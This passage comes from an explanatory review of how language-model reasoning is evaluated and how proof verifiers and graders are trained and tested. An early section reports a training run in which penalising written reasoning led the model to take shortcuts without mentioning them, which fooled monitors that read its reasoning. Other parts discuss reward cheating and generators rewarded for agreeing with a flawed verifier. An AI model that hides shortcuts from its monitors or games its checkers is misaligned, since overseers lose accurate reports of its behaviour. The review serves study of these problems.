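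Multiplying C and D, instead of adding them, makes cheating much less rewarding. Suppose D is 0.8 for an honest attempt and 0.05 for one that cheats. With C + D, cheating would receive 1.05 and an honest failure 0.8. With C × D, cheating receives 0.05, an honest failure 0 and an honest success 0.8. Damani and colleagues warn that training can be unstable and that the results depend on what the discriminator is given. When it was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length. In both programming experiments it received only the finished files, so its score did not directly reward or punish the written reasoning.

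### Penalising what a model writes

Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, from October 2026, describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Anyone who monitored the model by reading its reasoning would have overestimated how much its behaviour had improved. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

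The incident suggests that training on the text can make it weaker evidence. A model can avoid a penalty on its reasoning by changing what it does or by changing what it writes, and the second may be easier to learn. The rewards that Yu and colleagues added carry a similar risk. They encourage a model to write more, but it can earn them with detailed steps that are false. Fine-tuning on demonstrations also trains the text directly, so a model could learn to write like o3-mini without relying on what it writes. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, causal importance rose along with sufficiency, which is some evidence against this. Reasoning can also become less informative when training doesn't score it, as happened with outcome rewards on many of their 40 tasks.

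## Problems altered to be unfamiliar

A model may do well on published problems because it can reason, or because it saw similar problems in training. To find out which, researchers take a problem with a known answer, change its surface while keeping its logic, and compare the scores. The pen problem could change in three ways:

| Version | Problem | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Original | A shop has three boxes of 12 pens and gives away 6 pens. How many remain? | 30 |
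| New names and numbers | A bakery has seven trays of 15 rolls and gives away 8 rolls. How many remain? | 97 |
| Irrelevant clause | A shop has three boxes of 12 pens. Five of the pens are slightly shorter than the rest. The shop gives away 6 pens. How many remain? | 30 |
| More steps | A shop has three boxes of 12 pens and gives away 6 pens. It sells half of the rest, then a third of what is left. How many remain? | 10 |

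Each version tests a different explanation for a drop in accuracy. A model that has memorised the answer or the wording will do worse on the bakery problem. A model that misreads the irrelevant clause will subtract the 5 short pens and answer 25. If a model makes occasional slips in carrying out the steps, its accuracy will fall as the solution gets longer. The comparison works only if nothing else changes, though, and the bakery problem also has larger numbers, so a model could fail it through poor arithmetic. Asking the same question several times helps too, because a random slip comes and goes while a misreading tends to recur. (Checkers can also meet unfamiliar inputs, but these tests vary only what the solver sees.)

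### New numbers and irrelevant details

In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each, with new names and numbers. They also made versions with extra conditions and others with an irrelevant clause. In one problem, a 60-minute phone call costs 60 cents a minute for the first ten minutes and 50 cents a minute after that, for a total of $31. The harder version adds a third rate after 25 minutes and a discount on large bills, which brings the total to $18. The table shows results for five of the 25 models.

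| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Two extra conditions | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma2-9B-it | 87.0% | 79.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 74.0% | 74.6% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that the models were reproducing steps from their training data rather than reasoning logically. The scores with new names and numbers are weak evidence for this. Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, repeated that part of the experiment with 20 of the open models and found a statistically significant change in only eight. The new versions also had larger numbers on average, which accounted for half of these cases. For five of the eight models, the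 change was not significant under any of four other prompt formats.

Arithmetic mistakes could explain a good part of Gemma's eight-point drop, although Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic was not the problem. Their evidence was that 98.3% of Gemma's calculations were right on the new versions, compared with 98.9% on GSM8K. But if a solution needs four calculations, that difference would lower the chance of getting them all right from 96% to 93%.

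The irrelevant clauses hurt performance much more. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday, and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama-3-8B both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185. The models seem to have misread the problem rather than forgotten the method. When the researchers put eight solved versions of the same question in the prompt, without the irrelevant clause, several models did no better, although some weaker ones improved a lot. A few of the questions are confusing for people too. One asks how much more some loaves cost than some muffins "if we plan to donate" a few of each, and a reader could reasonably think the donation matters.

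Most of this weakness seems specific to older or smaller models. *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (2026) tested models on the same 100 problems. Only GPT-4o-mini collapsed when given distracting information, and the stronger models mostly coped with rewording and new formats. But the *AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) gives examples of harder, olympiad-style problems on which frontier models lost accuracy after changes that left the answer the same, such as renaming variables or adding typos. These are selected examples, so they don't show how common such failures are.

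### Longer puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) varied the length of a problem instead. They used four puzzles, including the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With n disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so five disks need 31 moves and eight need 255. A simulator checked every move, so the researchers had ground truth for each step as well as for the result. They collected 25 solutions from each model at each puzzle size, with a limit of 64,000 tokens.

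The accuracy of every reasoning model tested, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, eventually fell to nearly zero as the puzzles grew larger. Claude solved the five-disk Tower of Hanoi almost every time but began to fail at eight disks. As the puzzles approached the size where accuracy collapsed, the models started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi in the prompt made no real difference.

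Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that, at about ten tokens a move, solutions for more than 12 or 13 disks would not fit within the token limit. (Lawsen credits the AI model Claude Opus with most of the writing.) Some models had also written that they were stopping early "to avoid making this too long". Another puzzle, River Crossing, has no solution for six or more pairs of people with a boat that holds three, so the researchers had marked models wrong for not solving puzzles that cannot be solved. In a small, informal test, Lawsen also asked several models for a program that solves the 15-disk puzzle, and they nearly always wrote a correct one.

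Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this criticism and removed the impossible crossings and the towers with more than 12 disks. They replied that the collapse happens much earlier. Eight disks need only about 2,500 tokens, and the first wrong move typically came around move 40 of 255. The models failed River Crossing at three pairs, which takes 11 moves. On the point about programs, the researchers said they wanted to know whether a model could carry out the steps itself.

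The output limit therefore can't explain the main result, but neither side's evidence shows that the models didn't understand the Tower of Hanoi. A model can follow the right method and still make occasional mistakes. If it gets each move right 99% of the time, it will complete 31 moves 73% of the time, 255 moves 8% of the time, and 1,023 moves almost never. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) reports a test of this explanation, with disks labelled in random order so that a memorised solution would not help. Accuracy still collapsed, and the accuracy curve fitted the pattern expected if small random errors accumulate.

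Shojaee and colleagues object that R1's accuracy also collapsed when they removed the randomness from its choice of words. That doesn't rule out slips, because a model whose most likely next move is wrong will make the same mistake every time. *LEAD* (2026) uses a better test, which supplies the strategy and asks for the state of the puzzle after each move. This distinguishes choosing a wrong move from losing track of the disks.

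Slips are a poor explanation for River Crossing, where Claude went wrong after about four moves. Shojaee and colleagues suspect that larger versions of that puzzle are rare on the web, so the models had seldom seen one. This is plausible, but the researchers couldn't inspect the training text. Later models also have trouble with long solutions. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026), whose tests included GPT-5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, describes a similar collapse in the Tower of Hanoi once the solution is too long for a model to keep track of.

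### Small models with known training data

Researchers who train a model from scratch know exactly what its training data contains. Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) did this in *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?* with models of 62,000 to 3 billion parameters. The models learned to transform strings of letters either by replacing each letter with the one 13 places along the alphabet (APPLE becomes NCCYR) or by moving the first letter to the end (APPLE becomes PPLEA). Each problem applied two transformations in a row, and the model had to write out the intermediate string.

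The models were right every time on combinations they had been trained on. When trained on three of the four possible combinations and tested on the fourth, they were right 0.01% of the time. Models trained only on four-letter strings also failed on strings of three or five letters, and tended to add or drop letters to make four.

The two transformations give the same result in either order, so APPLE becomes CCYRN both ways. Models that had learned one order and were then asked to use the other always got the right answer but never the right intermediate string, because they followed the order they had learned. Checking only the final answers would have missed this error.

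Zhao and colleagues call step-by-step reasoning a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem, which in simplified form is

test error ≤ training error + 2Bd + a term that shrinks with more training data.

B is the largest possible error on one problem, and d measures how much the test problems differ from the training problems, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (no overlap). The theorem gives only an upper limit on the error. When d is 1, that limit is at least 2B, which is more than the largest possible error, so the theorem is consistent with a model failing on new problems but does not predict it.

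The experiments show that a model can learn to write perfect-looking steps without learning a procedure it can apply elsewhere. They are much weaker evidence about large models. Training on only two operations on letters does little to teach a model what an operation is in general, whereas a large model has seen an enormous variety of them. The failure was also easy to repair. Further training on data containing about 0.015% new examples was generally enough. Zhao and colleagues saw similar trends in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but only after fine-tuning them on the same kind of narrow data.

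### Arithmetic with the names removed

The Natural Number Game teaches people to use Lean by having them build arithmetic from a few axioms. Its theorems are simple, such as a + b = b + a, and their solutions are probably in the training text of most models. In *Evaluating the Architectural Reasoning Capabilities of LLM Provers*, Li (2026) therefore replaced the names of all the definitions, operations and theorems with random characters. The model still gets every definition and every earlier theorem, but nothing in the text identifies the operation as addition.

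Lean makes renaming an unusually clean test. A proof that is valid under the old names is also valid under the new ones, so the problems are logically just as hard. There is no final answer to guess and no judge that the strange names might also confuse, so any change in the score must come from the solver.

Li gave five models 68 theorems at six levels of renaming, from none to complete, with five attempts at each. Li plots accuracy and response time and tests whether they differed between the levels. In the table, p is the probability of differences at least as large as those observed if renaming had no effect, and values below 0.05 conventionally count as significant.

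| Model | Effect on accuracy | Effect on response time |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Fell (p = 0.024) | Rose (p = 0.0004) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Fell (p = 0.0001) | Rose (p < 0.0001) |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Not significant (p = 0.16) | Rose (p < 0.0001) |
| GPT-5 | Not significant (p = 0.086) | Rose (p = 0.0001) |
| DeepSeek-Prover-V2 | Not significant (p = 0.31) | Rose (p < 0.0001) |

Li concludes that the three models trained for reasoning kept the same accuracy. That is a little too strong, especially for GPT-5, because a test of this size could miss a modest decline. But the result counts against the idea that these models depend on familiar names. The models may have responded more slowly because they needed more reasoning, as Li suggests, but random strings also take more tokens to read and write.

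Renaming doesn't remove every clue, since a model could still recognise the structure of ordinary arithmetic. None of the models mentioned recognising it. Li would prefer a test with entirely new axioms, which would also show whether a model can reason about a structure that nobody has written about.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

The newest models rarely fail an easy question outright, so researchers have begun to measure how consistently they succeed. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that are easy for people, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The questions form 136 families, each with an original and three close variants. The researchers kept only questions that at least one model had got wrong during development, so the exam overstates how often models fail on everyday questions.

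Each of 18 models answered every question six times. The consistency score for a family is the probability that four answers to each of its four questions, drawn at random from the six, are all correct. If c is the number of correct answers to a question, the score is the product over the four questions of

C(c, 4) / C(6, 4).

Under this strict measure, a model that gives 23 correct answers and one wrong one gets 5/15 for the question it missed once, so its score for the whole family is 33%.

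| Model | Single try | Consistency | Consistency, mathematics and procedures | Consistency, vision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% | 98.3% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 97.3% | 86.9% | 96.0% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% | 97.5% | 77.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.8% | 83.4% | 92.5% | 73.9% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 80.5% | 97.5% | 69.9% |

These five models averaged 86% on consistency. If their mistakes had been spread evenly over all the questions, the figure would have been about 60%, so the mistakes must cluster on particular questions. Across all 18 models, roughly half of the lost consistency came from questions that a model never got right, and half from questions it got right only sometimes.

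Memorisation explains little of this. The originals were new, and models did about equally well on them and on the variants. In only 8% of wrong answers did a model solve the familiar version of a question or accept a false premise, for example by giving the textbook answer to a riddle with an altered condition. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, mostly misjudged positions and miscounted objects. (These shares come from a judge, Claude Fable 5.2, which was also one of the models tested, but a second judge agreed on the cause in 84% of cases.)

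Extra reasoning also helped much more with one kind of mistake than the other. When Gemini 4 Carbon reasoned for longer, its consistency rose from 55% to 98% on mathematics and procedures, but only from 67% to 70% on vision. More reasoning gives a model a chance to catch a slip, but it doesn't help much if the model has misperceived the picture.

People also got some of this exam's original questions wrong. They answered 91% correctly without calculators or other tools, although Mirzadeh and colleagues assumed that someone who understands an easy problem will almost never get it wrong. Each person had one attempt and saw no variants, so there is no human figure to compare with the models' 86%.

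## DeepSeekMath-V2: a model trained to check written proofs

The tests in the previous section all had a known answer, a simulator or Lean as ground truth. A proof written in prose has none of these, which is why DeepSeek left proofs out of R1's training. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (November 2025) describe how the company has since added them. They start from two faults of outcome rewards: a right answer doesn't guarantee right reasoning, and a problem that asks for a proof may have no final answer to compare. Models trained on final answers also often accepted proofs with obvious logical flaws when asked to check them.

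The DeepSeek team therefore trained a verifier to grade whole proofs without a reference solution, and used its grades to train a model that writes proofs. The verifier gives each proof a single score with a written explanation, unlike the step-level verifiers trained on PRM800K.

### Training the verifier

The team collected 17,503 problems from Art of Problem Solving, a website for competition mathematics. They favoured olympiads, team selection tests and problems since 2010 that ask for a proof. One of DeepSeek's models wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematical experts then scored a random sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound one with minor errors or omissions got 0.5, and one with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0.

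The verifier started from a model that DeepSeek had already fine-tuned on reasoning in mathematics and programming. It reads a problem and a proof, lists any faults, and gives a score. If the expert's score is s and the verifier's is s′, the reward for a review in the right format is

1 − |s′ − s|.

A verifier that gives 1 to a proof the expert scored 0.5 earns 0.5. If the expert scored the proof 0, it earns nothing.

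This reward depends only on the score, so a verifier can earn it with a wrong review. An expert would give 0 to the flawed pen solution, in which three boxes of 12 make 34 pens. A verifier that also gives 0 earns the full reward, even if its review leaves out the multiplication error and wrongly states that the shop had four boxes.

General-purpose models sometimes reach the right verdict on a proof for the wrong reasons. In *AdvancedMathBench*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had 11 models judge 888 model-written proofs that experts had annotated. On average, the models rejected 57% of the invalid proofs. The figure fell to 45% when a model's reasons also had to agree with the experts'.

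### Checking the checker's criticisms

DeepSeek's remedy was a second model, the meta-verifier, which checks the review instead of the proof. Experts scored a set of reviews on whether the faults they named were real and justified the score, and the meta-verifier learned to predict these judgments. The verifier's reward then became

(1 − |s′ − s|) × m,

where m is the meta-verifier's score for the review: 0, 0.5 or 1. The complaint about a fourth box is invented, so m is 0 and the verifier earns nothing.

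The extra reward improved the verifier's reasons, raising the average m on held-out proofs from 0.85 to 0.96, but did not change the accuracy of its scores. The meta-verifier both supplied this reward and measured the improvement, so part of the gain may come from reviews that the meta-verifier in particular scores highly. Shao and colleagues report no expert ratings of the reviews from before and after the reward was added.

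The meta-verifier can't catch faults that the verifier misses. Its instructions are to judge only the faults listed in a review, so a review that lists none passes even if the proof contains obvious errors.

A meta-verifier could also dismiss a valid objection. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) guards against this in a system that first rewrites a proof as separate components. A second checker may dismiss the first checker's objection only by quoting a passage of the original proof that supplies what the rewritten version lacks. This makes valid objections harder to dismiss, but the second checker also can't reject an objection for being mathematically wrong.

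### Rewards for self-assessment

The next step was to train a proof generator on the verifier's scores. Shao and colleagues had noticed that when a generator wrote a proof and assessed it in the same response, it tended to call the proof correct even where the separate verifier easily found flaws. They therefore rewarded the assessment as well as the proof:

R = 0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m.

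Here, s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the generator's score for its own proof, and m is a rating of the faults named in the self-assessment.

| Verifier's score for the proof | Self-assessment | Calculation | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (flawed) | Names the real faults and gives 0 | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 1 | 0.24 |
| 0 (flawed) | Calls the proof perfect | 0.76 × 0 + 0.24 × 0 | 0 |
| 1 (sound) | Calls the proof perfect | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 1 | 1 |
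| 1 (sound) | Gives 0 | 0.76 × 1 + 0.24 × 0 | 0.76 |

The generator gets a higher reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, but a sound proof earns much more than either. It therefore does best by finding and fixing the faults in its draft before it finishes.

However, s now comes from the verifier and not from an expert, so the generator can get a higher reward for agreeing with the verifier than for assessing its proof correctly. Suppose the proof contains an error that the verifier doesn't detect, so that s is 1. The generator gets a reward of 1 if it calls the proof perfect. If it points out the error, it gets at most 0.88 when it gives itself a score of 0.5, and 0.76 when it gives itself 0.

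### Labels from repeated checking

As the generator improved, its errors became subtler and experts needed longer to grade its proofs, so the team automated the grading. The verifier writes many reviews of each new proof, and the meta-verifier checks several times each review that reports a fault. A majority of these checks decides whether the review is valid. If enough valid reviews agree on the lowest score, the proof gets that score as its label. If no review reporting a fault is found valid, the label is 1. The team discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, these labels entirely replaced human ones. Shao and colleagues report that the labels agreed well with expert judgments, but give no figures.

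The method repeats the review to find flaws that a single pass misses. If each pass has a 0.1 probability of finding a flaw and the passes are independent, eight passes all miss it 43% of the time, and 64 passes all miss it about 0.1% of the time (0.9⁶⁴). But the passes all come from one model reading the same text. If the model always accepts a certain kind of false lemma, every pass misses the flaw. The proof then gets the label 1, and the next verifier learns to accept the same mistake.

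Even a small share of flaws that the verifier can never find makes the calculation far too optimistic. Suppose a verifier has a 10% chance per pass of finding each of 95% of flaws, and no chance of finding the other 5%. After 64 passes, 5.1% of the flawed proofs remain undetected. Someone who measured only the average detection rate, 9.5% per pass, and assumed the passes were independent would expect 0.17%.

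In *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, Han (2026) works out the general case, which Aksu's odds rule left open. Each wrong answer has its own probability α of passing a check, so the share of wrong answers that survive k checks is the average of αᵏ. The wrong answers that survive the early checks mostly have a high α, which makes each further check less useful. In Han's example, half the answers are correct and always pass, a wrong answer passes a check 30% of the time on average, and two verdicts on the same wrong answer have a correlation of 0.3.

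| Number of checks | Wrong answers among those accepted, if checks are independent | Wrong answers among those accepted, with correlation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.1% | 23.1% |
| 2 | 8.3% | 13.3% |
| 5 | 0.24% | 4.7% |
| 10 | 0.0006% | 1.8% |

These figures come from the formula and not from a real verifier, but they show how quickly the independence assumption goes wrong. Han also derives a ceiling. If a share p of all proofs is sound, and a share u of the flawed ones can never be caught, then however many checks one adds, the share of accepted proofs that are sound can't exceed

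p / (p + (1 − p)u).

If u is 5%, the ceiling is 95% when half of the proofs are sound, but only 17% when 1% are sound, as may happen with open research problems. Han advises changing the kind of checker, for instance to another family of models or an external tool, instead of adding passes.

*Escaping the Cognitive Well* (Dang, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence of such failures in an earlier system, where a solver kept revising its proof in response to a grader's objections. On 28 of 30 hard olympiad-style problems, the solver settled on a solution that this grader gave full marks in five separate calls. A grader that had a reference solution rated most of these solutions completely wrong. Dang and colleagues traced this to a loophole in the instructions for the system's own grader, so better instructions might have prevented some of it. But a solver that revises until the grader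 stops objecting is also, in effect, searching for errors that the grader can't detect.

Their own system takes each doubtful claim out of the proof and gives it to fresh copies of the model as a separate problem. One copy tries to prove the claim and another tries to prove its negation. The copies don't see the surrounding argument, so it can't persuade them. A proof of the negation shows that the solver should abandon the approach.

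### Pessimistic verification

Anyone who checks a proof repeatedly has to decide how to combine the verdicts. A majority vote helps if most checks are right, but most checks miss a subtle flaw. If each of 12 checks independently has a 10% chance of finding a flaw, at least one finds it 72% of the time, while a majority finds it only about once in 20,000 times.

Huang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions*, therefore reject a proof if any pass finds an error. In their tests, majority voting made almost no difference, while the pessimistic rule kept improving with more passes. Their best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops as soon as it finds an error. With GPT-5-mini on 1,000 olympiad-level solutions graded by people, it caught about 82% of flawed solutions, compared with 66% for a single check, but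 accepted 85% of sound ones, compared with 92%. The ratio β/α in the odds rule rose from 2.7 to 4.6.

The drawback is more false rejections, which add up over repeated passes as they do over the steps of a long proof. How much this matters depends on the quality of the objections. Huang and colleagues read samples of solutions that their method had rejected but human graders had marked correct. Of 20 objections from GPT-5, nine identified critical errors that the graders had missed, nine concerned minor errors, and two were nonsense. Of 20 from Qwen3-30B, a much smaller model, 18 were nonsense. Objections from a weak checker therefore need to be screened by something like DeepSeek's meta-verifier before they are used to reject a proof, but a strong checker may be more accurate than the human graders.

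The rule also helped a solver that revised its work. On the six problems of the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), Gemini 3 Pro scored 13 of 42 points without any checking, 17 with 12 checks of the whole proof, and 22 with the version that divides the proof, which also used fewer tokens than the 12 whole-proof checks. The researchers graded these solutions themselves, and six problems are too few to measure the difference precisely. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) applies the same principle to research mathematics, rejecting a proof for one concrete fatal defect no matter how many reviews accept it.

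### Results, and who graded them

DeepSeek's search for difficult proofs also has a pessimistic stopping rule. For each problem, a single model, the final generator, writes 64 proofs and 64 reviews of each, then uses the reviews to revise the best proofs. The search stops when a proof passes all 64 checks, or after 16 rounds. Dang and colleagues estimate the cost at up to $3,000 a problem.

Experts graded some results, and DeepSeek's own verifier graded the others. The CMO is China's national olympiad, the Putnam is a competition for North American undergraduates, and IMO-ProofBench is a set of 60 proof problems compiled at Google DeepMind.

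| Test | Graded by | Result |
|---|---|---|
| IMO 2025 | Experts | 5 of 6 problems solved |
| CMO 2024 | Experts | 4 of 6 solved, with partial credit for another |
| Putnam 2024 | Experts | 118 of 120 points |
| IMO-ProofBench, basic half | Experts | 99.0% |
| IMO-ProofBench, advanced half | Experts | 61.9% |
| 91 in-house problems | DeepSeek's verifier | Ahead of GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in all five subjects |
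| 31 problems shortlisted for IMO 2024 | DeepSeek's verifier | Scores rose with more rounds of revision |

The expert grades are good evidence that the model can write sound proofs. The best human score on the same Putnam was 90. The grades are weaker evidence about how the model handles unfamiliar problems. All of these competitions took place before the paper appeared, the Putnam nearly a year before, so the training text may have included solutions.

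The verifier's own grades deserve much less weight. Unlike GPT-5 and Gemini, DeepSeek's generator was trained to score well with this verifier. The verifier had also learned from proofs by DeepSeek's models, so the style of other models' proofs may have been less familiar to it. In both tests, a majority vote of the reviews decided whether a proof was correct. Huang and colleagues found this rule nearly useless for catching errors.

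A later regrading shows that a model can grade proofs more generously than experts do. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Nemotron-Cascade 2*, had another DeepSeek model grade each of DeepSeekMath-V2's proofs for the advanced half of IMO-ProofBench 64 times. The average score was 73.8%, compared with 61.9% from the experts. When they set a proof's score to zero if any of its 64 grades was zero, the result was 57.7%. They adopted this rule after seeing the discrepancy, so the closer match isn't independent evidence for the rule, but it is what one would expect if the model misses serious errors most of the times it grades a proof.

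### Mathematics or style

A verifier could also match the experts' scores by learning what good proofs look like. In *Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection*, Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues (2025) wrote a crude rule that accepts a proof only if it contains three hyphens in a row and its problem doesn't contain the word "triangle". The rule agreed with human graders 65% of the time, more often than GPT-4.1 did. It worked because models often fail at geometry, and the OpenAI models that wrote many of the correct proofs used hyphens to separate sections.

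The researchers then trained Qwen3-30B as a grader by reinforcement learning on about 3,000 human-graded proofs. On a harder set of competition proofs, the share of accepted proofs that were correct rose from 23% to 54%. They also tested the grader on solutions to 19 difficult problems with numerical answers, where half of the solutions were right and style gave little indication of which ones. The share of accepted solutions with the right answer rose only from 60% to 63%, and the grader accepted far fewer of the right solutions than before training. Mahdavi and colleagues suspect that it had learned to detect missing justifications more than false mathematics.

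DeepSeek's verifier may not share this weakness, since it is a larger model trained on different data, but the paper reports no comparable test. The meta-verifier's ratings can't show whether the verifier has the weakness, because a review can be right about a missing justification and still overlook a false lemma.

### The method at the 2026 olympiad

Two groups at the chip maker NVIDIA have built on DeepSeek's method. Yang and colleagues used its search with a model of 30 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active at a time, and report a score of 35 out of 42 on the 2025 IMO. A co-author who had won an IMO gold medal graded the solutions to all but one of the problems, and a model graded the other.

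A stronger test came in 2026, when the system described in *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) officially took part in the IMO. The problems were new, and IMO graders marked the proofs. The system scored 30 of 42 points, one above the gold-medal threshold. It used three versions of NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra: the public one, one fine-tuned on demonstrations, and one trained by reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning used DeepSeek's reward design, but with a weight of 1 on the proof and 0 on the self-assessment. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* doesn't report a comparison with DeepSeek's original reward weights, but self-assessment is probably less important when separate checks follow.

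During the search, the fine-tuned and reinforcement-trained versions each checked every proof eight times, and the system accepted a proof only if it received full marks in all 16 checks. The researchers tested this rule and others on 300 proofs from an earlier run. For ground truth, they used a jury of three models from other companies: Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

| Checkers | Full marks required | Flawed proofs accepted | Sound proofs rejected |
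|---|---|---|---|
| Public version | 8 of 8 | 31.6% | 22.8% |
| Reinforcement-trained | 8 of 8 | 12.4% | 64.2% |
| Fine-tuned | 8 of 8 | 4.5% | 69.1% |
| Reinforcement-trained and fine-tuned | 16 of 16 | 1.1% | 81.3% |
| Reinforcement-trained and fine-tuned | 14 of 16 | 17.0% | 59.4% |
| All three | 24 of 24 | 1.1% | 82.9% |

Rejecting a sound proof does less harm here than accepting a flawed one, so the system can be useful even though it rejects four fifths of sound proofs. A rejected proof stays in the pool, where the models can revise it or the system can submit it if it finds nothing better, whereas accepting a flawed proof ends the search. This also explains why the researchers didn't relax the rule to 14 verdicts, which would have let through about 15 times as many flawed proofs.

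The last row of the table is a small test of whether the public version's errors are independent of the others'. The 16-verdict rule accepted two proofs that the jury had marked down. The public version accepts 31.6% of flawed proofs overall, so if its errors were independent, it would have had only a 10% chance of accepting both. It accepted both, with full marks in all eight of its checks. One had only a minor formal gap. The other was worthless, because it relied on a false claim about symmetry and a counterexample refutes its result, yet it received full marks in all 24 checks.

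The jury gave that proof zero, which supports Han's advice to use different families of models. But the jury can miss errors too. At the competition, the internal verifier and the jury both estimated the system's score at about 32, while the official score was 30. The difference came entirely from the two problems that the system failed to solve, where both gave the proofs more credit than the IMO graders did. The overestimate is small, and the verifier had accepted neither proof. Still, the 1.1% in the table leaves out any errors that the verifiers and the jury both missed.

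### Grading instead of demonstration

In DeepSeek's training, experts graded proofs and reviews of proofs. Shao and colleagues mention no expert-written proofs for the model to imitate. Judging a proof is usually quicker than writing one, and a grader can reward an approach they would never have thought of. But the paper doesn't report how many proofs the experts graded, so it is hard to tell how much labour the method saved.

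The model also relied on earlier training and human work. DeepSeek had already fine-tuned it on reasoning, the problems came from human competitions, and experts helped grade the generator's proofs until the last two rounds of training.

Both NVIDIA groups returned to demonstrations, but took them from stronger models. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned on 816,000 proofs and reviews by a DeepSeek model. Moshkov and colleagues used about 415,000 examples from a newer DeepSeek model, more than half of them reviews. Moshkov's group also compared versions of Nemotron on 30 problems, with each version writing, checking and revising its own proofs. After the first round, counting only accepted proofs, the fine-tuned version had 70 of 210 points and the reinforcement-trained version had 47. After eight rounds, counting also the best remaining attempt at each unsolved problem, the reinforcement-trained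 version had 180 points, the fine-tuned version 165 and the public version 162. The demonstrations mainly helped the model score higher early on, while most of the lasting gain came from training on a verifier's grades.

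## Testing model graders with flawed proofs and false theorems

A model trained on a grader's scores is also trained on the grader's mistakes, so it matters which flaws the grader misses. To test this, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, planted errors in correct solutions to the six problems of the 2025 USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO). Model-written proofs are a poor test because nobody controls which errors they contain. The resulting benchmark, Trojan-Bench, has 48 solutions with grades from 0 to 7. The 71 planted errors include 27 logical gaps, 18 misapplied theorems, 12 conceptual errors and 8 calculation errors.

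Some of the errors are small. One problem is to prove that, for every large enough odd number n, all the digits of nᵏ in base 2n are greater than some given number. The correct solution states that nᵏ has at most k digits, then shows that each of the k digits is large enough. A version that leaves out the first step loses one of the seven points, because it doesn't establish that nᵏ has no other digits.

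### Measuring agreement

Two experts independently graded all 48 solutions. They gave the same grade to 58% of them and came within one point on 85%. They then discussed their disagreements and agreed on one grade for each solution, which served as the ground truth for the models.

A simple percentage of matching grades can mislead, since a grader that gives everything 7 will be right about every perfect proof. Ospanov and colleagues mainly use quadratic weighted kappa instead:

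κ = 1 − (mean squared difference between the paired grades) / (mean squared difference if the grades were paired at random).

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose an expert gives four proofs 0, 0, 7 and 7, and three graders mark the same proofs:

| Grader | Grades | Actual pairs | Random pairs | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0, 6, 7 | 0.5 | 21.5 | 0.98 |
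| B | 0, 7, 7, 7 | 12.25 | 24.5 | 0.50 |
| C | 7, 7, 7, 7 | 24.5 | 24.5 | 0 |

Grader B matches the expert on three proofs and A on only two, but A has the higher kappa because its errors are small. Grader C matches the expert on half of the proofs but has a kappa of 0 because its grades are unrelated to the quality of the proofs.

The two experts agreed with a kappa of 0.76. Ospanov and colleagues treat 0.70 as the minimum for a usable grader, a threshold they take from guidance on automated scoring in education.

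### How the models did

The researchers tested 20 models, 14 of them in two settings. In one, the model received the problem, the solution to grade, a correct reference solution and the marking scheme. In the other, it received only the problem and the solution to grade. The table shows results for nine models, with 16 grades averaged for each solution. A positive bias means the grades were too high.

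| Model | κ with reference and scheme | κ without | Bias with reference and scheme | Bias without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 0.69 | 0.42 | −0.67 | −1.46 |
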